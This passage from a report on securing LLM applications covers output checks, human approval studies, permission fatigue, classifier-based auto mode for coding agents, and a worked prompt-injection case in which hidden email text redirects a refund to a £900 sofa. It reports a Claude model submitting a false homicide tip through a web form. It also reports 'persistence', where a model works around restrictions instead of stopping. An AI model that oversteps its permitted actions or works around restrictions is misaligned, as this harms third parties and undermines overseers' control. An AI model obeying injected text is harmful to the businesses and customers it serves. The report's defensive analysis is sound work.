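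Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the model's instructions. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions protects against only what its author thought of. A tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the false tip even if no one had foreseen it.

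Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which a model that cannot finish its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects this behaviour.

A site, such as a link shortener, may redirect a request to an address that the tool should refuse. A fetching tool that restricts addresses therefore needs to check the new address each time a site redirects the request. This also protects against attackers who redirect requests deliberately.

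These cases do not show how often such errors occur. Anthropic chose which of them to publish, and its models were often in tests that gave them more freedom than a support assistant would have.

### Which checks catch which errors

Output encoding and sandboxing do not test whether an answer is correct, and an injection filter has nothing to detect when the prompt contains no attack. Catching mistakes requires other checks, and the most obvious check is often unsuitable.

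| Error | A check that misses it | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A reply gives the returns period as 60 days instead of 30 | Encoding the reply | Comparing the number with the returns policy |
| A program needs an invented package that an attacker has registered | Looking up the name in the registry | Refusing packages that are not on the company's own list |
| An order look-up does not test who owns the order | Trying it with a customer's own order | Trying it with somebody else's order |
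| An agent submits a form on another organisation's website | Checking that every field has the right format | Giving the agent a tool that can only read pages |

To check a statement against its source, the application can require the model to quote the passage it relied on, then use ordinary code to confirm that the passage appears word for word in the returns policy. This catches invented rules but misses real passages that the model has misapplied, such as a 60-day period that covers only Christmas presents. For the facts that matter most, the model can return only a label, such as "returns period", and the application can insert "30 days" from the retailer's records. Air Canada had the correct policy on its website, so comparing the chatbot's answer with that page could have exposed the contradiction.

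Limits on authority, such as the one in the retailer's refund function, reduce the harm even from errors that nobody has detected.

A company might also ask a second model to check the first, as the Five Eyes agencies suggest. This works best when the two models make unrelated mistakes, and Churilov's results suggest that they often don't. All five models in the study invented the same 104 package names. Those names were under 5% of the distinct invented names but about 42% of all mentions of invented packages (2,699 of 6,363). The models may have invented a name in answer to different questions, so the overlap does not measure how often a second model would approve the first one's mistake. It does suggest that agreement between models is weak evidence that a package exists, and a list of approved packages is cheaper and more reliable.

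### Whether "untrusted" is the right word

A returns period that a model invented fits the usual definition of untrusted input only loosely, since the customer, the retailer and whoever wrote the policy may all have been honest and careful. One could reserve "untrusted" for output that an attacker may have influenced and call the rest "unverified".

The argument for using the single word "untrusted" to cover both attacks and mistakes is practical. A payment system cannot distinguish a refund request caused by a hostile email from one caused by a mistake, so it has to apply the same limit to both. With two labels, somebody would have to decide which applied, and a developer who was sure that no attacker could reach a system might leave out checks that also catch mistakes.

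The word "untrusted" can mislead people who buy safeguards. A manager who takes it to mean "possibly hostile" may think an injection filter solves the problem, and then nobody will compare the assistant's replies with the returns policy. The word also suggests that text can be trusted once it has passed a check. Encoding makes a script harmless, but checks on form don't correct a false statement.

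Mistakes and attacks also need to be measured differently. If the retailer checks 300 randomly chosen replies and finds none false, the true error rate is probably below 1%, because at a rate of 1% a sample that size would contain no false replies only about one time in twenty. That estimate is useful as long as customers keep asking similar questions and the model stays the same. It is almost useless for judging the risk from attacks, because an attacker does not choose questions at random and can keep sending whichever one works.

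"Untrusted" is therefore a good word for developers who write the code around the model, as long as it covers mistakes as well as attacks. For employees who read summaries or answer customers, "unverified" is probably better, because it reminds them to check the statement against a source.

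## Studies of people checking and approving model output

Much of the security guidance relies on a person to approve important actions. In three experiments published since August 2026, people let through between 40% and 86% of the flaws or unwanted actions researchers had planted. Approval can still be worthwhile, but its value seems to depend on how many requests a person receives and what the screen shows.

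### Programmers reviewing code

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Stanford University in which 33 people used a coding assistant and 14 worked without one. Most were students. In a task that involved adding a record to a database, 36% of the people with the assistant wrote code that was open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others. In all five tasks analysed, the assistant's users also rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the others rated theirs. Across all five tasks, the difference in the security of the code fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models of 2022 were also much weaker than today's.

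*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people check an agent's finished work. The researchers gave 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a flaw that the supplied tests did not reveal, although the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. People fixed 28 of these 71 flaws. In 79% of the cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

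Participants went beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of their checks could not have exposed the flaw. One program was supposed to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five of the 35 cases where participants' own tests exposed a flaw, they overlooked it. A manager who wants generated code checked should therefore specify what to test.

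Labelling code as AI-generated, a measure on BSI's checklist, may not be enough to ensure careful review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as the work of a language model. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers did not count the faults that participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

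### Advice that looks well supported

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Some of the clearest measurements of this bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare experts' decisions with known answers.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The product was simulated, so these figures do not predict error rates in a hospital.

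Model advice can also improve accuracy overall while leading some people to abandon correct answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, read a model's answer with its cited sources, and then decided whether to change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did.

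These numbers are small, and the questions with convincing sources may have been harder. Even so, a retailer should be careful about showing a passage from the returns policy next to a refund request, because a genuine but irrelevant passage could make a wrong request more persuasive.

Experts do not always defer to model output. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The pathologists had made their own assessment before receiving the suggestion and were reluctant to abandon it. Employees who approve refunds usually have not made an earlier assessment.

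People also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The same review reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. Making a request easier to check is therefore probably a better use of screen space than showing the model's explanation.

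### Permission requests and fatigue

Coding agents can ask for permission many times in a session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. These figures don't prove that users were careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would accept 99.9% of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests they think harder about a plan than about a single command. They may also reject a plan because they want something different.

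A better test is to plant a dangerous request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic commissioned such a study with 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused a request that displayed a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others, which fits approval fatigue, where people stop paying attention because they have already approved so many requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own files.

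Asking people to approve fewer actions does not always improve their decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of the seven. Reviewing fewer actions brought no measurable benefit, perhaps because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone.

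Approval rates varied widely by type of action. Of the people who decided on each action individually, 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, 35% let it read private messages, and 88% let it make an unrequested call to the airport. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask", rather than "allow" or "never", for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about, and blocked only about 40% of all unwanted actions. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

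Many developers admit to paying limited attention to permission requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a university study, surveyed 115 software practitioners recruited through professional contacts and social media. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual review may be less careful than these figures suggest. Because the survey covered individuals, it cannot show how many organisations require staff to review output before using it.

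Agents can also make requests faster than one person can check them. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". If checking a request properly takes a minute, an agent that makes one every ten seconds would need six full-time reviewers. Another interviewee could not follow what several agents were doing at once.

Approval requests can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request did not make the action's effects clear. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

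### What developers changed

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August it made auto mode the default on several plans. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature that passes final approval to a separate reviewing agent (Osmani, *Agentic Autonomy Levels*).

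In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%, a small gain given that everyone would be interrupted.

Anthropic sells the product, and the study used commands that were clearly dangerous. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes, the classifier missed 17%. It often detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

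Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Supervising agents this way can work for code that a developer can restore from an earlier version. It is less suitable for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone interrupts.

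### When approval is worth the time

A person can stop an attack that software has missed, such as the malicious code that an open-source maintainer caught in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. According to ICAEW, the institute reported that human review was critical to limiting the damage. But the maintainer was reviewing a stranger's contribution, and people are probably more suspicious of those than of requests from their own company's assistant.

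Approval makes most sense for actions that are rare, expensive and hard to reverse, especially when no rule in code can determine whether they should go ahead. If ten of the retailer's 200 daily refunds exceed £100, an employee can spend five minutes on each and finish in under an hour. Hurried reviews of all 200 might be worse than none, because managers would think the refunds were safe.

The approver also needs facts that the model did not supply, because a hostile email may have influenced the model's summary. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that bury the dangerous part of a request under harmless text or cause the agent to write a misleading summary. Its solution for web browsers takes the recipient and amount from the action about to run, shows them where a web page cannot alter them, and checks again just before execution that nothing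 has changed. A program stood in for the human approver in the tests, so they did not measure whether people would read the screen.

### Two screens for a £900 refund

Suppose a customer emails the retailer about a broken £40 lamp. Hidden text in the email leads the model to request a refund on the same customer's £900 sofa instead. The refund function accepts the order, but the amount is above the £100 cap on automatic refunds, so the request goes to an employee. A poor screen might look like this:

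```
Refund ready for approval
The customer's item arrived damaged. The order and the
returns policy have been checked and the request is valid.

[Approve]     [Approve all refunds today]
```

The model wrote the text, which leaves out the product and the amount. An employee who has read the customer's email would assume that the refund was for the lamp. Clicking the second button would also remove the safeguard for the rest of the day. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had taken similar shortcuts, by bypassing permission requests or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

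A better screen takes its facts from the tool call and the retailer's own records:

```
Refund above £100
Order 52304        Grey sofa, delivered 3 March
Customer paid      £900.00
Refund requested   £900.00 to original card, ending 4417
Sofa returned      No
Photo of damage    None

Customer's email (full text, not verified):
"The lamp I bought last week arrived broken..."

[Ask customer]     [Refuse]     [Approve £900.00]
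```

The employee can now see that the email is about a lamp and the order is for a sofa, which is reason enough to stop. The order details come first, so a long email cannot push them out of sight. The application shows the email as plain text, which reveals any words the sender hid in white or tiny type. It leaves out the model's opinion of the claim, because a confident recommendation could discourage the employee from checking. The approval covers only this order and amount, and the refund function still runs its own tests before paying.

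Reviewers using the better screen will still miss some frauds. If the customer claims that the sofa arrived torn and attaches a photograph of someone else's torn sofa, all the details will be consistent with each other. For a sofa, the retailer could insist on collecting it before paying the customer.

The retailer can test how well its employees use the screen by occasionally adding a false request that cannot lead to a payment. Telling them afterwards which ones they missed may also help, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden flaws when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a task without a flaw came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If employees approve half of the false requests, the retailer should assume they approve a similar share of real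 ones with equally visible errors, and set a daily limit on large refunds in code.
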